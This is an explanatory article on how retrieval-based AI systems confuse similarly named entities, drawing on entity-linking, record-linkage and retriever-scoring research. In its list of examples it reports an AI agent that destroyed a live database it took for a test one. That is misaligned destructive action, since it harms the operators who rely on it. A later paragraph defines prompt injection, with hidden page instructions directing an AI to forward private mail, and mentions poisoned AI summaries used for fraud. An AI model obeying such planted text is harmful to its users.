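# Referent confusion in AI systems that rely on retrieved documents

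## What does it mean for an AI system to use a document about the wrong thing?

Referent confusion is an error in which an AI system treats a document about one thing as if it were about another, usually one with a similar name or description. The referent of a name is the person, firm, product or place that the name stands for. "Andrew Jackson" stands for the seventh president in a history of the United States, but may stand for somebody else in a university's alumni records. The error matters most in systems that look things up before they answer or act, because a lookup can return an accurate document about the wrong Andrew Jackson.

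Something like this happened in May 2024, soon after Google began putting AI-written summaries above its search results. Fortune (2024) reported that when asked which US presidents went to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Google's system answered that Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, had graduated in 2005, and William Harrison in 1953 and 1974. The information came from a university page that listed the graduation years of alumni who share a president's name, with a note explaining this. The page was accurate and the answer matched its names and years, but the answer was false because it applied them to the presidents instead of the alumni.

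### How a system answers from documents

A language model is a program that, after training on a very large body of text, produces new text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. On its own, it can use only information from its training, which won't include a contract from last week or a company's internal manual. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies such material when a user asks a question. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement as two stages, in which a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the query and a language model then writes an answer from those passages.

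The passages are usually chunks, short pieces of a document that the system stores and retrieves separately. Reuter and colleagues cut their contracts into pieces of 500 characters, about the length of a paragraph. The retriever ranks each chunk by its similarity to the query and ignores the rest of the document. If the explanatory note on a page like the Wisconsin one ends up in one chunk and the names in another, a model that receives only the names has "Andrew Jackson" and a year, with nothing to indicate that this is a different man.

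An agent is a language model that can act by using software tools, as well as write. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request known as a tool call, such as a search, a database command or a purchase. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. Most tool calls need a target, such as a particular database or account, and the model has to fill it in, often from something it has just retrieved.

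### Three conditions

Let A be the thing that a question or task concerns, and B some other thing. Referent confusion occurs when

1. the question or task is about A;
2. the document is about B; and
3. the system applies B's facts or instructions to A.

All three conditions have to hold. A search that returns a page about B does no damage if the model doesn't use the page. The definition includes the word "instructions" because many documents, such as manuals and repair procedures, are meant to guide action, and a correct procedure for one machine can wreck another.

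Whether a document is about the wrong thing then depends on when A and B count as different. *AutoOntic* (2026), a method for building databases of facts from text, uses a substitution test in which two expressions denote the same thing only if every statement true of one is true of the other. "Chris Nolan" and "Christopher Nolan" pass this test, but "Nobel Prize" and "Nobel Prize in Physics" fail because the first is a family of awards and the second is one member of it.

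Researchers call a thing an entity and the words that refer to it a mention. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two difficulties in matching them. One is that a mention can fit several entities, as "Obama" fits both Barack and Michelle. The other is that an entity can have several mentions, as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" refer to the same team. So neither a matching name nor a different one settles whether a document is about the right thing. *Time and Space* (2026), a design for the memory of personal assistants, gives an example in which "mom" refers to both a mother and a mother-in-law in one family's records. If software picks one of them when it first encounters the word, it may store a wrong link that looks the same as a correct one and is hard to fix with later evidence.

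A law, manual or policy holds only for a certain entity, version, place or period, which is its scope. Applying it to a case outside that scope is a scope mismatch, and the test is again whether what holds for B also holds for A.

### What gets mistaken for what

The range of confusable things is much wider than people with common names:

- People: an AI system treated the columnist Fintan O'Toole and the actor Peter O'Toole as one man, by the columnist's own account in The Irish Times (2025).
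- Companies: the search consultant Forrester, in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer*, warns of similarly named firms in one industry, and of a franchise branch and its parent brand.
- Contracts: non-disclosure agreements in one database can be almost identical apart from party names and dates, as Reuter and colleagues note.
- Product models: two versions of a NIVEA sun spray, SPF50+ and SPF30, have nearly the same description in the shop catalogues behind *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (2026).
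- Software versions: a function can be experimental in one release of a program and on its way out in a later one.
- Jurisdictions: in the error analysis of *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, 4 percent of cases were answers that cited a document and mistook its jurisdiction.
- Test and live systems: in July 2026 the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

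A system can confuse two things because they share a name or because they are alike in nearly every other way. Namesakes may have only the name in common, so a line of biography is often enough to tell them apart. With contracts, sprays and software releases, nearly everything matches except a detail such as a party's name or a version number, and a retriever that ranks by overall similarity gives that detail little weight. The system then tends to pick something close to the right item. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) compared ways for shopping agents to use web shops and found that failed purchases usually came from choosing the wrong variant of a product, and seldom from problems with the cart or the checkout.

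### Neighbouring errors

Several other faults produce answers that look much the same from outside, and they need different repairs.

A model can invent facts without being given a wrong document. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, passages that contained the answers, and the model still described the Jutland Peninsula as a large body of water. Another error in the same experiment is easier to mistake for referent confusion. When asked who directed *Schindler's List*, the model answered Liam Neeson, a name it had taken from the passage. The answer named the wrong person, but the document was the right one, so the error does not meet the second condition.

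A document can be outdated and still be about the right thing, such as a page that names a firm's former chief executive. The distinction is less clear when a question specifies a date or version. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of models on US company filings, counts using the wrong fiscal period and using the wrong company as separate errors. But if a question is about a particular software release, the manual for a later release is about something else, even though it is newer.

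Sources can also disagree about a single entity. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) examined 38 of 50 questions on company accounts for which a web-searching agent had scored zero. The agent reliably identified the right company but gave the wrong figure. For AIM ImmunoTech, the loss per share was $0.12 in the reference filing and $30.92 on the open web. Reverse share splits and changes in the share count can cause differences like this.

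Referent confusion differs from deception and prompt injection because it requires neither a falsehood nor an attacker. In August 2026, Google's search displayed a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had died. Vandals had edited his Wikipedia article, according to the OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026). The article was about the right man, but it was false. Fraudsters can exploit the same weakness. An Oregon man allegedly used manipulated AI summaries to pass himself off as a professional football player, according to Dupré's *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (2026). In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a page that direct any AI system processing it to do something its user never wanted, such as forwarding private mail. In referent confusion, the page contains true statements or sound directions about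 another case, so a filter for lies or malice would not detect the problem.

Published lists of errors put referent confusion under different headings, which makes their counts hard to combine. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) classifies as "misinterpretation" a case in which a model combined facts about two defendants. *Fin-RATE* treats a wrongly identified company as a misunderstanding of the query. *CrossLex* (2026), a test on the law of several jurisdictions, uses the terms "jurisdiction confusion" and "rule swapping".

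### Three situations, three good answers

What a system ought to do depends on where the uncertainty lies.

Sometimes the question itself is ambiguous. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024), a benchmark made of documents about different entities with the same name, gives the example "When is ACL 2024?" A web search returns one page on the Austin City Limits music festival and another on the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and nothing in the question favours either. A good answer, which Lee and colleagues call a complete answer, gives the dates of both: two October weekends for the festival and August 11 to 16 for the conference. The worst kind, in their view, is a merged answer, which combines facts about several entities without saying which belongs to which. How to rank the options in between is less clear. They argue that if the user is far more likely to mean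 one namesake than the others, a plain answer about that one can be more useful than a refusal. This leeway suits conversation better than action. An agent about to delete an account can't hedge by listing three candidates, so it should ask which one the user means.

In other cases the question is clear about what it refers to, but the retrieved documents cover several similar things. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how stable the function assert.CallTracker is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a widely used platform for running JavaScript programs. A standard retriever returned pages for versions 14.21.3, 15.14.0 and 16.20.2. The function is deprecated in 16.20.2, meaning that developers should stop using it, while the earlier pages list it as experimental or stable. Describing all three versions, the right approach for "ACL", would be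 a poor answer here because the user named a version and only the page for that version is relevant. For questions about people, *SkillRubric* (2026), which generates written guidance for agents, recommends a similar process. The agent should list a few candidates, discard those that conflict with the clues even if they are the most famous, and confirm one person before extracting the fact.

In the last and most dangerous case, the question is clear but every retrieved document is about something else, so the model has no correct document to compare them with. Reuter and colleagues asked whether the non-disclosure agreement of a company called Evelozcity lets the receiving party independently develop similar information. Their baseline retriever returned the heading of an agreement belonging to ROI Corporation, even though the collection contained Evelozcity's agreement, which has a clause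 on this point. A model given only the ROI passage could not tell whether the right contract was absent from the collection or the search had missed it. In either case, it should search again if it can, and otherwise decline to answer and say that it found nothing on Evelozcity's agreement.

When the auditing component of *TRACE* (2026), a system that fills gaps in product catalogues, searches the web to confirm a value, it must verify the exact brand, model, variant, size and pack. A page about a similar variant leaves the value "unverified". The system passes the audit if it reasonably abstains because the product doesn't match, but fails if it abstains when the value was plainly there to extract.

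Strict abstention loses some useful answers. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) examined a RAG assistant for repairing a large industrial system and found that, when the right procedure was missing, the model could often adapt a strongly similar one to good effect. But in the same experiments, when the question was inaccurate, no context was added and no matching procedure was on file, 72 percent of the responses were wrong and another 20 percent were incomplete. A sensible compromise is for the system to say, for example, that it has no procedure for the engineer's pump and then offer the one for a similar pump. This answer does not present B's instructions as A's, so the third condition is not met, and the engineer can judge whether the pumps are similar enough.

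### Why checking the citations does not catch it

The obvious way to test an answer with citations is to open each source and check whether it supports the sentence. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web, checks whether the link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. "Andrew Jackson graduated in 2005" would pass when checked against the matching entry on the Wisconsin page, because the test compares only the wording, which agrees. The test works much better when the claim and the source give different names, which doesn't happen with namesakes. For example, *SEVA* (2026), an automatic checker, correctly rejected the claim that Marie Curie discovered penicillin when the source named Alexander Fleming.

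Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, traced the flaw to an assumption in the way researchers score long answers. A common measure, FActScore, splits a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and divides the number that a source such as Wikipedia supports by the total. This presumes that true facts add up to a true text. Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, wrote a biography of "Dick Hanley" with a birth in 1936 and a death in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, the death that of an American football figure. Wikipedia supports every fact, the score is 100 percent, and the man in the biography never existed. (A German court applied similar reasoning to Google in September 2026, by Forrester's account.)

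Their corrected measure, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one individual. It then finds the Wikipedia entity that best fits each group and checks the group's facts against that entity's page alone. When human annotators scored 100 biographies by the same Llama model, the average fell from 94.8 percent under the old measure to 78.4 percent under the new one. Chiang and Lee argue that citation recall, the share of sentences that their own citations fully support, has the same flaw, but their experiment does not demonstrate this. The models they tested had citation recall of only about 55 to 73 percent, so the experiment produced no case of a text that was false as a whole even though its citations supported nearly every sentence.

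Even the corrected measure misses some errors, because it chooses the entity that best fits the answer and uses only the name from the question. If a user asks about Dick Hanley the swimmer and receives an entirely accurate biography of the football figure, the answer gets a perfect score because all its facts fit one entity. Checking an answer for consistency can reveal a blend of two people, but detecting that one person has been substituted for another, as in the Wisconsin case, requires comparing the entity in the document with the entity in the question.

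## What has research on entity linking learned about telling namesakes apart?

Checking whether a document and a question concern the same entity is similar to entity linking, which computer scientists have studied since the mid-2000s. Entity linking software takes a mention in a text and finds the one catalogue entry it refers to. The catalogue is usually Wikipedia or Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of structured facts. *LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) gives the example "France hosted the 2024 Olympics in Paris", where "Paris" should lead to the entry for the French capital, not the one for Émile Zola's 1897 novel *Paris*.

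Entity linking systems have become good at picking the right namesake from a list that includes it, but they are much worse at recognising when the right one isn't on the list. An AI system has the same problem when its search returns only documents about somebody else.

### From a name to an entry

Most entity linking systems work in four steps. *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (Li, Galimov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a hard mention from a line of financial news, "Target fell 1.52 or 3 percent to 48.77". The first step is to find the mention, in this case by marking "Target" as a name. The second is to list candidates, the catalogue entries that the name could refer to. For "Target", they include an American retailer, its Canadian subsidiary, an Australian department store chain, a British television series and a 1985 film. Wikipedia has millions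 of entries, so the list has to be short (Li and colleagues use 30), and if the right entry is missing, no later step can add it.

In the third step, the system scores each candidate on how well it fits the name and the surrounding text. The news item also mentions Saks and Home Depot, two other American retailers, which favours the American company. Finally, the system chooses the candidate with the best score or returns NIL to indicate that the catalogue has no entry for the entity meant.

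Short mentions make it harder to list candidates. *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models* (Vollmers, Zahera and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Angelina met her partner Brad and her father Jon in AK", where a lookup of "Brad" would return many people. Vollmers and colleagues therefore had a language model expand the short forms first, so that "Angelina" became "Angelina Jolie" and "AK" became "Alaska". The model sometimes expanded phrases that were not in the text, and the linking step sometimes produced titles that Wikipedia doesn't have, so the researchers filtered out both. These filters can't catch an expansion to the wrong Angelina if she has her own Wikipedia page.

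### Fame times fit

A simple way to score a candidate is to multiply two quantities:

score(entity) = P(entity | name) × P(context | entity)

An entity linking system can score each entity a name might refer to using two quantities. The first is how often people who use the name mean that entity, which the system can estimate by counting where Wikipedia links with that wording lead. The second is how likely the surrounding words would be if the text were about that entity. Dividing each candidate's score by the sum of all the scores turns the scores into probabilities.

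"Abe Lincoln" is a familiar name for the sixteenth US president, and it was also the name of a jazz trombonist. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Sentence | Candidate | How often the name means him | Fit of the context | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Abe Lincoln was a tall man." | President | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.0098 | 98% |
| | Trombonist | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2% |
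| "Abe Lincoln played in Los Angeles." | President | 0.98 | 0.0005 | 0.00049 | 71% |
| | Trombonist | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 29% |
| "Abe Lincoln took a trombone solo." | President | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.000098 | 9% |
| | Trombonist | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 91% |

The president starts out 49 times as likely as the trombonist (0.98 divided by 0.02), so the context has to favour the trombonist by more than 49 to 1 to outweigh that. Playing in Los Angeles favours the trombonist by only 20 to 1, so the president remains more likely. A trombone solo favours the trombonist by 500 to 1, which is enough to make him the more likely match. If a question contains little besides a name, the second factor is about the same for everyone, so the most famous person ranks first. Search engines have a similar bias towards famous entities.

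Choosing the most famous entity with a given name often works on ordinary text. Haffoudhi and colleagues cite results for a system that always picks a name's most frequent meaning, tested on ZELDA, a collection of nine English test sets drawn from news, web pages and social media. The system gets 64.7 percent right on average, but 14.9 percent on the set whose entities each have a more famous namesake.

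### Three ways to use the context

The formula treats each mention separately, although the names in a text also help to identify one another. "Brad" and "Jon" could each refer to many people, but Brad Pitt and Jon Voight both have close ties to Angelina Jolie, so the three fit together. *Robust Disambiguation of Named Entities in Text* (Hoffart, Yosef and colleagues, 2011) presents a method that uses such ties to resolve all the mentions in a text jointly. It builds a graph whose nodes are the mentions and their candidates. Links between a mention and a candidate are weighted by how well the two match, and links between candidates by how closely they are related. The algorithm looks for a densely connected part of the graph that keeps exactly one candidate for each mention. This works best when a text stays on one subject. A passing reference to something unrelated can be matched to the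 wrong entry because that entry is more closely related to the other entities in the text.

Later systems needed less information about each entity. BLINK, which Wu, Petroni and colleagues described in *Scalable Zero-shot Entity Linking with Dense Entity Retrieval* (2019), needs only a short description. It uses encoders, neural networks that turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. One encoder processes the mention with its context, another processes the descriptions, and the system shortlists the entries whose numbers are closest to the mention's. The descriptions don't depend on the mention, so the system can encode them all in advance and then search 5.9 million candidates in 2 milliseconds. A slower network then re-ranks the shortlist by processing the mention and its context together with each description in turn. Many retrievers in RAG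 systems also encode queries and texts separately for speed.

GENRE, the subject of *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020), generates the title of the right entry piece by piece, as a language model generates any other text. *Multilingual Autoregressive Entity Linking* (2021) gives its score for an entity as the product of the probabilities of the pieces:

score(entity) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

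Here x is the text with its mention, and y₁ to yₙ are the pieces of the title. A tree of valid titles restricts each new piece to those that can still lead to a real title. GENRE needed about a twentieth of the storage of its rivals, and adding an entity requires only adding an unambiguous title. Only the title then distinguishes namesakes, as "Abe Lincoln (musician)" would. Because GENRE can produce only valid titles, its output is always an entry in the catalogue, even when the text is about someone who has no entry.

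### What language models have added

General-purpose language models can choose among candidates without training on examples of linked mentions. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) gave a model a passage, 16 candidates with descriptions, and the option of answering "None of the candidates". On the ZELDA sets, the trained system VERBALIZED averaged 82.3 out of 100. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 86.3 with candidates from BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, and 88.5 with candidates from VERBALIZED.

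The gains were largest on two sets built from names that a famous entity shares with a lesser-known one. When GPT-5.4-mini chose from VERBALIZED's candidates, the score rose from 65.9 for VERBALIZED alone to 84.8 where the text meant the famous entity, and from 66.3 to 83.8 where it meant the lesser-known one. For the lesser-known entities, BM25 ranked the right one first in only 12.3 percent of cases but included it among its 16 candidates in 84 percent, and the model scored 74.8 with those candidates. So a search that ranks namesakes badly can still be useful if something better makes the final choice. However, the model was also biased toward famous meanings. In several reports of sports matches, it linked "England" to the country even though the national football team was on the list.

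Comparing the candidates side by side seems to improve accuracy a good deal. The LELA system of Haffoudhi and colleagues first scores each candidate separately and then has a language model reason over the ten best together. They tested it on ZESHEL, a benchmark that draws on fan encyclopedias about subjects such as *Star Trek* and Lego. Taking the candidate with the highest separate score gave an accuracy of 27 percent. Having the language model choose among the ten raised this to 83 percent, slightly above the best earlier system, which was trained for the task. When they used another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching off its reasoning lowered accuracy from 77 to 54 percent. These figures overstate the accuracy of all the systems, because they count only mentions whose right entry was among the candidates, and the benchmark's keyword search missed it for 32 percent of mentions. The method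 is also slow, taking 7 to 44 seconds per mention depending on the model. On the ZELDA sets, where its competitors had seen the same entities in training, LELA scored 77 and VERBALIZED scored 82.

To save money, Li and colleagues sent only hard mentions to a reasoning model and left the rest to ReFinED, a fast conventional linker. A small classifier separated the two groups using signals such as how similar the candidates were to one another. It judged between 50 and 67 percent of mentions easy, depending on the test set, and cut the text the reasoning model had to process or produce by about 58 percent. They report gains over ReFinED of up to 4.47 percentage points when the best of four reasoning models is picked separately for each test set. With any one model used throughout, the average gain over the six sets is less than one point, partly because ReFinED did better on Wikipedia text,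 which it was trained on.

Entities with little written about them remain difficult. In *Think Before You Link*, Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) let a small reasoning model search Wikipedia repeatedly while it worked out what a mention in a captioned picture or news text referred to. Across five Asian languages, the model was 87.9 percent accurate, against 81.1 percent for the best earlier system. They counted an entity as rare if it was in the bottom 5 percent on any of 15 measures, such as page views or the number of Wikipedia languages that cover it. The model got 31.1 percent of rare entities wrong, compared with 8.4 percent of the others.

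Neither reasoning nor search was enough by itself in this experiment. Reasoning without search made no significant difference on rare entities. Keyword search helped a model without reasoning on several groups of rare entities, but lowered its overall accuracy from 83.5 to 78.6 percent, because irrelevant results displaced answers that it would otherwise have got right. Even for the best combination, in 72 percent of the errors the search never returned the right entity. Sometimes the model had guessed wrongly before it searched. Japanese newspapers abbreviate the United States to the single character 米, which the model took for a surname. It searched for "Mi surname" and never tried "United States". In another 23.5 percent of the errors, the model considered the right entity and rejected it. (About a fifth of all the errors were differences in the form of a name, so the error rates somewhat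 overstate how often the model confused one thing with another.)

### When no entry is right

The survey *Neural Entity Linking* (2020) points out that Wikipedia has articles on several people called Scott Young, but none on the cricketer who played for the Stenhousemuir club. If his name appears in a match report, a system that links names to Wikipedia should return NIL, meaning that no article matches. Similarly, a system that relies on retrieved documents should recognise when every document a search has returned is about someone else.

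The survey lists four common ways to decide that a mention has no matching entry, a result called NIL. The simplest is to return NIL when the candidate list is empty, but this doesn't help with namesakes because they appear on the list as candidates. A system can also require a minimum score, rank NIL among the candidates as if it were an entity, or train a separate classifier to accept or reject the top-ranked candidate.

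The Abe Lincoln example shows why some such provision is necessary. Suppose the sentence is "Abe Lincoln mended our boiler on Tuesday", about a plumber with no entry, and the fit, again using invented numbers, is 0.000001 for the president and 0.000002 for the trombonist. The president still gets a probability of 96 percent, despite the tiny fit, because the calculation divides the total between only the two men on the list. NIL can be added as a third candidate with 1 percent of the uses of the name, which reduces the president's share from 98 to 97 percent. If its fit is 0.001, since a boiler is an ordinary thing to find in a text about an unknown person, NIL gets a probability of about 91 percent. In practice, NIL's share and fit are hard to choose because a catalogue contains no data on the people it leaves out.

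A list can lack the right entry for different reasons. *Learn to Not Link* (2023) separates missing entities from phrases that match a title but don't name anything, such as "target" in "the firm missed its target". It found that a system needs enough training examples of both kinds to learn to return NIL. Polat and colleagues also distinguish an entity that the catalogue lacks from one that it has but the search failed to find. A model can't distinguish these two cases from the list alone, just as a model that received only ROI Corporation's agreement could not determine whether Evelozcity's was on file.

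#### Why systems prefer a wrong entry to none

One reason is that ranking always puts one candidate first, even if none is correct. Another is that the usual measure leaves out mentions whose entity isn't in the catalogue. Vollmers and colleagues, among many others, report their results this way. Polat and colleagues note that the measure also treats every abstention as an error, so a system scores no worse by guessing than by abstaining. *Learn to Not Link* found that accuracy figures are inflated when researchers ignore mentions with no catalogue entry, known as NIL.

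In a test on occupational skills, 813 of the 1,824 mentions had no counterpart in the catalogue, a European classification of skills and occupations called ESCO. Haffoudhi and colleagues report that BLINK and GENRE, both trained on this catalogue, correctly returned "unknown" for 1.4 and 1.7 percent of the 813. Their own system did so for 5 to 39 percent, depending on the language model and the search method. Magistral-Small, the best of their models on the fan encyclopedias, did so least often. No system was as accurate overall as a rule that always answers "unknown", which is right in 44.6 percent of cases.

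Models too seldom answer that no candidate is right, even when they are explicitly given that option. When the right entity was missing from the BM25 candidates of Polat and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini answered "None of the candidates" in 45 percent of cases, and the highest figure for any model was 56 percent. With VERBALIZED's better candidates, the right entity was missing half as often, but GPT-5.4-mini gave that answer in only 35 percent of those cases, and the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 75 to 59 percent. Haffoudhi and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the skills test, where the search method that found more of the right entries also led to fewer correct "unknown" verdicts. A likely explanation is that a better search engine returns more plausible wrong candidates.

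#### Asking the question separately

Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026), in *It's All About the Confidence*, studied texts from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, in which many of the people and places have no Wikidata entry. Their simple remedy was to let a language model reject every candidate. In one version of their system, a single prompt asked the model to choose the best candidate, or to return nothing if none matched with high confidence. In the other, a first prompt asked only whether the mention corresponded to any of the candidates, and the model chose one only if it had answered yes.

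The table gives their results when the language model handled every mention. The scores run from 0 to 1 and cover both links and NIL verdicts.

| Test set | Share of NIL | Language | Single prompt | Separate NIL question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsEye (newspapers) | 43.4% | German | 0.488 | 0.556 |
| | | Finnish | 0.470 | 0.509 |
| | | French | 0.593 | 0.647 |
| | | Swedish | 0.504 | 0.518 |
| MHERCL (music periodicals) | 29% | English | 0.700 | 0.700 |
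| | | Italian | 0.685 | 0.698 |
| HIPE-2020 (newspapers) | 26.0% | English | 0.672 | 0.723 |
| | | German | 0.615 | 0.587 |
| | | French | 0.692 | 0.679 |
| AJMC (commentaries on Greek classics) | 2.4% | English | 0.496 | 0.470 |
| | | German | 0.521 | 0.485 |
| | | French | 0.635 | 0.570 |

Santini and colleagues conclude that a model asked to choose a candidate and decide whether the answer is NIL in the same step is biased towards choosing an existing candidate, and that it should be asked about NIL separately where NIL is common. The NewsEye results support this in all four languages. The HIPE-2020 results are mixed. German and French scores fell, but they rose slightly in a variant that accepted the retriever's first choice whenever its confidence was high and used the language model only for the rest.

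The separate question made results worse on the classical commentaries, where NIL detection was poor in any case. The best versions of the system scored between 0.129 and 0.167 on NIL verdicts there, against 0.746 on the English newspapers of HIPE-2020. About nine in ten of the NIL verdicts on the commentaries were wrong, largely because only about 24 in 1,000 mentions are truly NIL. In the English commentaries, the system caught 22 percent of these, or about 5, and raised roughly 48 false alarms among the other 976 mentions. If it had caught the same proportion and raised false alarms at the same rate on NewsEye, where 434 in 1,000 mentions are NIL, more than three quarters of its NIL verdicts would have been right. A system's report that a mention refers to someone else is therefore more reliable where such mentions are common.

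The opposite failure occurred in Swedish, where the system recognised only 18 percent of the true NIL cases and linked the rest to entries for other things. Some apparent failures were faults in the answer key, since NIL labels can become outdated as the catalogue grows. When Santini and colleagues inspected 100 errors, they found that 18 were correct links, mostly because Wikidata had gained the entry after annotators marked the mention as NIL.

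### Comparing records directly

Often there is no authoritative catalogue, only two overlapping lists, such as the customer files of two merged firms. Entity resolution, also known as record linkage or entity matching, is the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a fast filter picks out pairs worth comparing, such as records with the same postcode, and a matcher then checks whether the records in each pair match.

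Fellegi and Sunter introduced the classic method for matching records in 1969. It compares two records field by field and gives more weight to fields where agreement is stronger evidence of a match. If m is the probability that a field agrees when the records describe the same person, and u is the probability that it agrees when they don't, then agreement multiplies the odds of a match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u). As a made-up example, suppose birth years agree in 95 percent of pairs that describe the same person and 2 percent of pairs that don't. A shared birth year then multiplies the odds of a match by about 48, and a different one cuts them to about a twentieth.

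Such fields can correct misleading similarities or differences between names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) notes that "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97 on a common measure of spelling similarity, while "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50. Dasanaike compared Fellegi–Sunter software with newer methods that use language models. Using only names and birth years from a million North Carolina voter records, all of them linked nearly every voter correctly. The older software found few matches between names in different scripts, and the newer methods did much better. But when Dasanaike removed the true match for one voter in five, the older software did better than his own method did with a preset cutoff that needed no labelled examples. In this record-linkage version of NIL, too, the method that was better at matching by meaning was not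 better at declining to match.

Language models can also follow the field-by-field procedure. *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025) instructs a model to compare the individual words in two records, then attributes such as brand or price, and only then decide whether the records describe the same thing.

About 90,000 names are shared by 100 million people, or about 1,100 people per name, according to US census figures in *Monte Carlo Methods for Top-k Personalized PageRank Lists and Name Disambiguation* (2010). The Web People Search evaluations (WePS), which began in 2007, tested how well systems could tell namesakes apart on web pages, which have no fields to compare. The organisers gave each system around 100 pages from a web search for one name. The system had to sort the pages by person without knowing how many people there were, according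 to *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (2014). A page could belong in several groups, because a bookshop's search results, for example, may list works by different authors with the same name.

This task is closer than entity linking to what an AI assistant faces after a web search. Sorting the pages by person would keep the assistant from blending two people's facts into one biography, as in the case of Dick Hanley. The assistant would still have to decide which group, if any, the user's question is about.

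### When there is no catalogue

Entity linking assumes a fixed list in which each entry describes one entity. An assistant that searches the open web or a company's files seldom has such a list. Dozens of contracts may concern the same supplier, and a single contract may concern three, so no contract serves as the entry for any one supplier. There is also no large body of links from which to estimate how often "Miller" means one customer rather than another. Where firms have catalogues, they are often private, and Haffoudhi and colleagues note that labelling examples for them is hard to outsource because it requires specialised knowledge and raises privacy problems.

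The published accuracy figures also come from favourable conditions. In most of the tests, a mention appears in a passage with clues to what it refers to, whereas a question to an assistant may contain little more than a name. The test that Pengpun and colleagues used was designed to include only entities with an article in English Wikipedia, which most people in a firm's correspondence don't have.

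One workaround is to build a small catalogue from the documents themselves. *Combining Knowledge Graphs and NLP to Analyze Instant Messaging Data* (2025) describes a system for Italian criminal investigations, where hardly anyone of interest is in Wikipedia. The system links people's names only to participants in the seized chats. When a classifier labels a link as wrong, the system marks the mention as NIL and groups it with others that seem to refer to the same unknown person, so "steve brown" and "steve" go together and "Tom" stays separate. Both the classifier and the grouping step were trained on mentions that people had linked by hand. A company that has just connected an assistant to its shared drive is unlikely to have such data.

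## Why does search return documents about the wrong thing?

A retriever ranks texts by how closely they resemble the question, and a text about the wrong entity can resemble it more closely than a text about the right one. Documents about a famous entity tend to outrank those about a lesser-known one with the same name. Some documents, such as standard contracts, are nearly identical apart from a name or a date, and when they are split into chunks, the chunks often lack the name. Because a retriever only ranks texts, it returns its best matches even when no document in the collection is about the right entity.

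### How a retriever scores a text

The older method is word matching. Its standard formula, BM25, gives a text points for every query word that it contains:

score(query, text) = Σ rarity(w) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL))

The sum runs over the words w in the query. Rarity is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of texts in the collection divided by the number that contain w. In a collection of 10,000 chunks, a company name that occurs in 10 of them has a rarity of about 6.9. If half the chunks contain the word "agreement", its rarity is about 0.7. In the second factor, f is the number of times the word occurs in the text, and L is the text's length relative to the average. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and each occurrence adds less in a longer text. The constants k and b control the strength of these two effects.

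The newer method compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces for the query and for each text. A widely used retriever of this kind is DPR. As Yamada, Ri and colleagues explain in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (2025), it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products:

score(query, text) = q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + … + qₙtₙ

Training adjusts the encoder so that it gives a question numbers similar to those it gives the passages that answer it. A search for "staff turnover" can then find a passage about employees leaving, even if the two share no words.

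Neither formula has a step for working out which entity the question means, or whether the text is about that entity. The name affects the score, but so does everything else in the text. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) found that embedding models from OpenAI and Voyage capture a good deal of information about names, and that changes in capitals, accents or initials usually made little difference. However, *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that embedding models favour identical wording, so a query and document score higher if both say "US" than if one says "US" and the other says "United States". This can favour a page about a namesake that uses the exact name in the question over a page about the right person that uses a different form of the name.

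Larger encoders are better at judging how related two things are, but closely related things can still be distinct. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) tested three sizes of the Qwen3-Embedding model on 20 difficult sets of names, one of which included the Treaty of Paris of 1763, the Treaty of Hubertusburg of the same year, and the city of Paris. The two larger models reliably separated closely related names from distantly related ones, but the smallest did not. *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025) tested several embedding models on whether two terms meant the same thing, and none could match synonyms without also matching some terms that meant different things.

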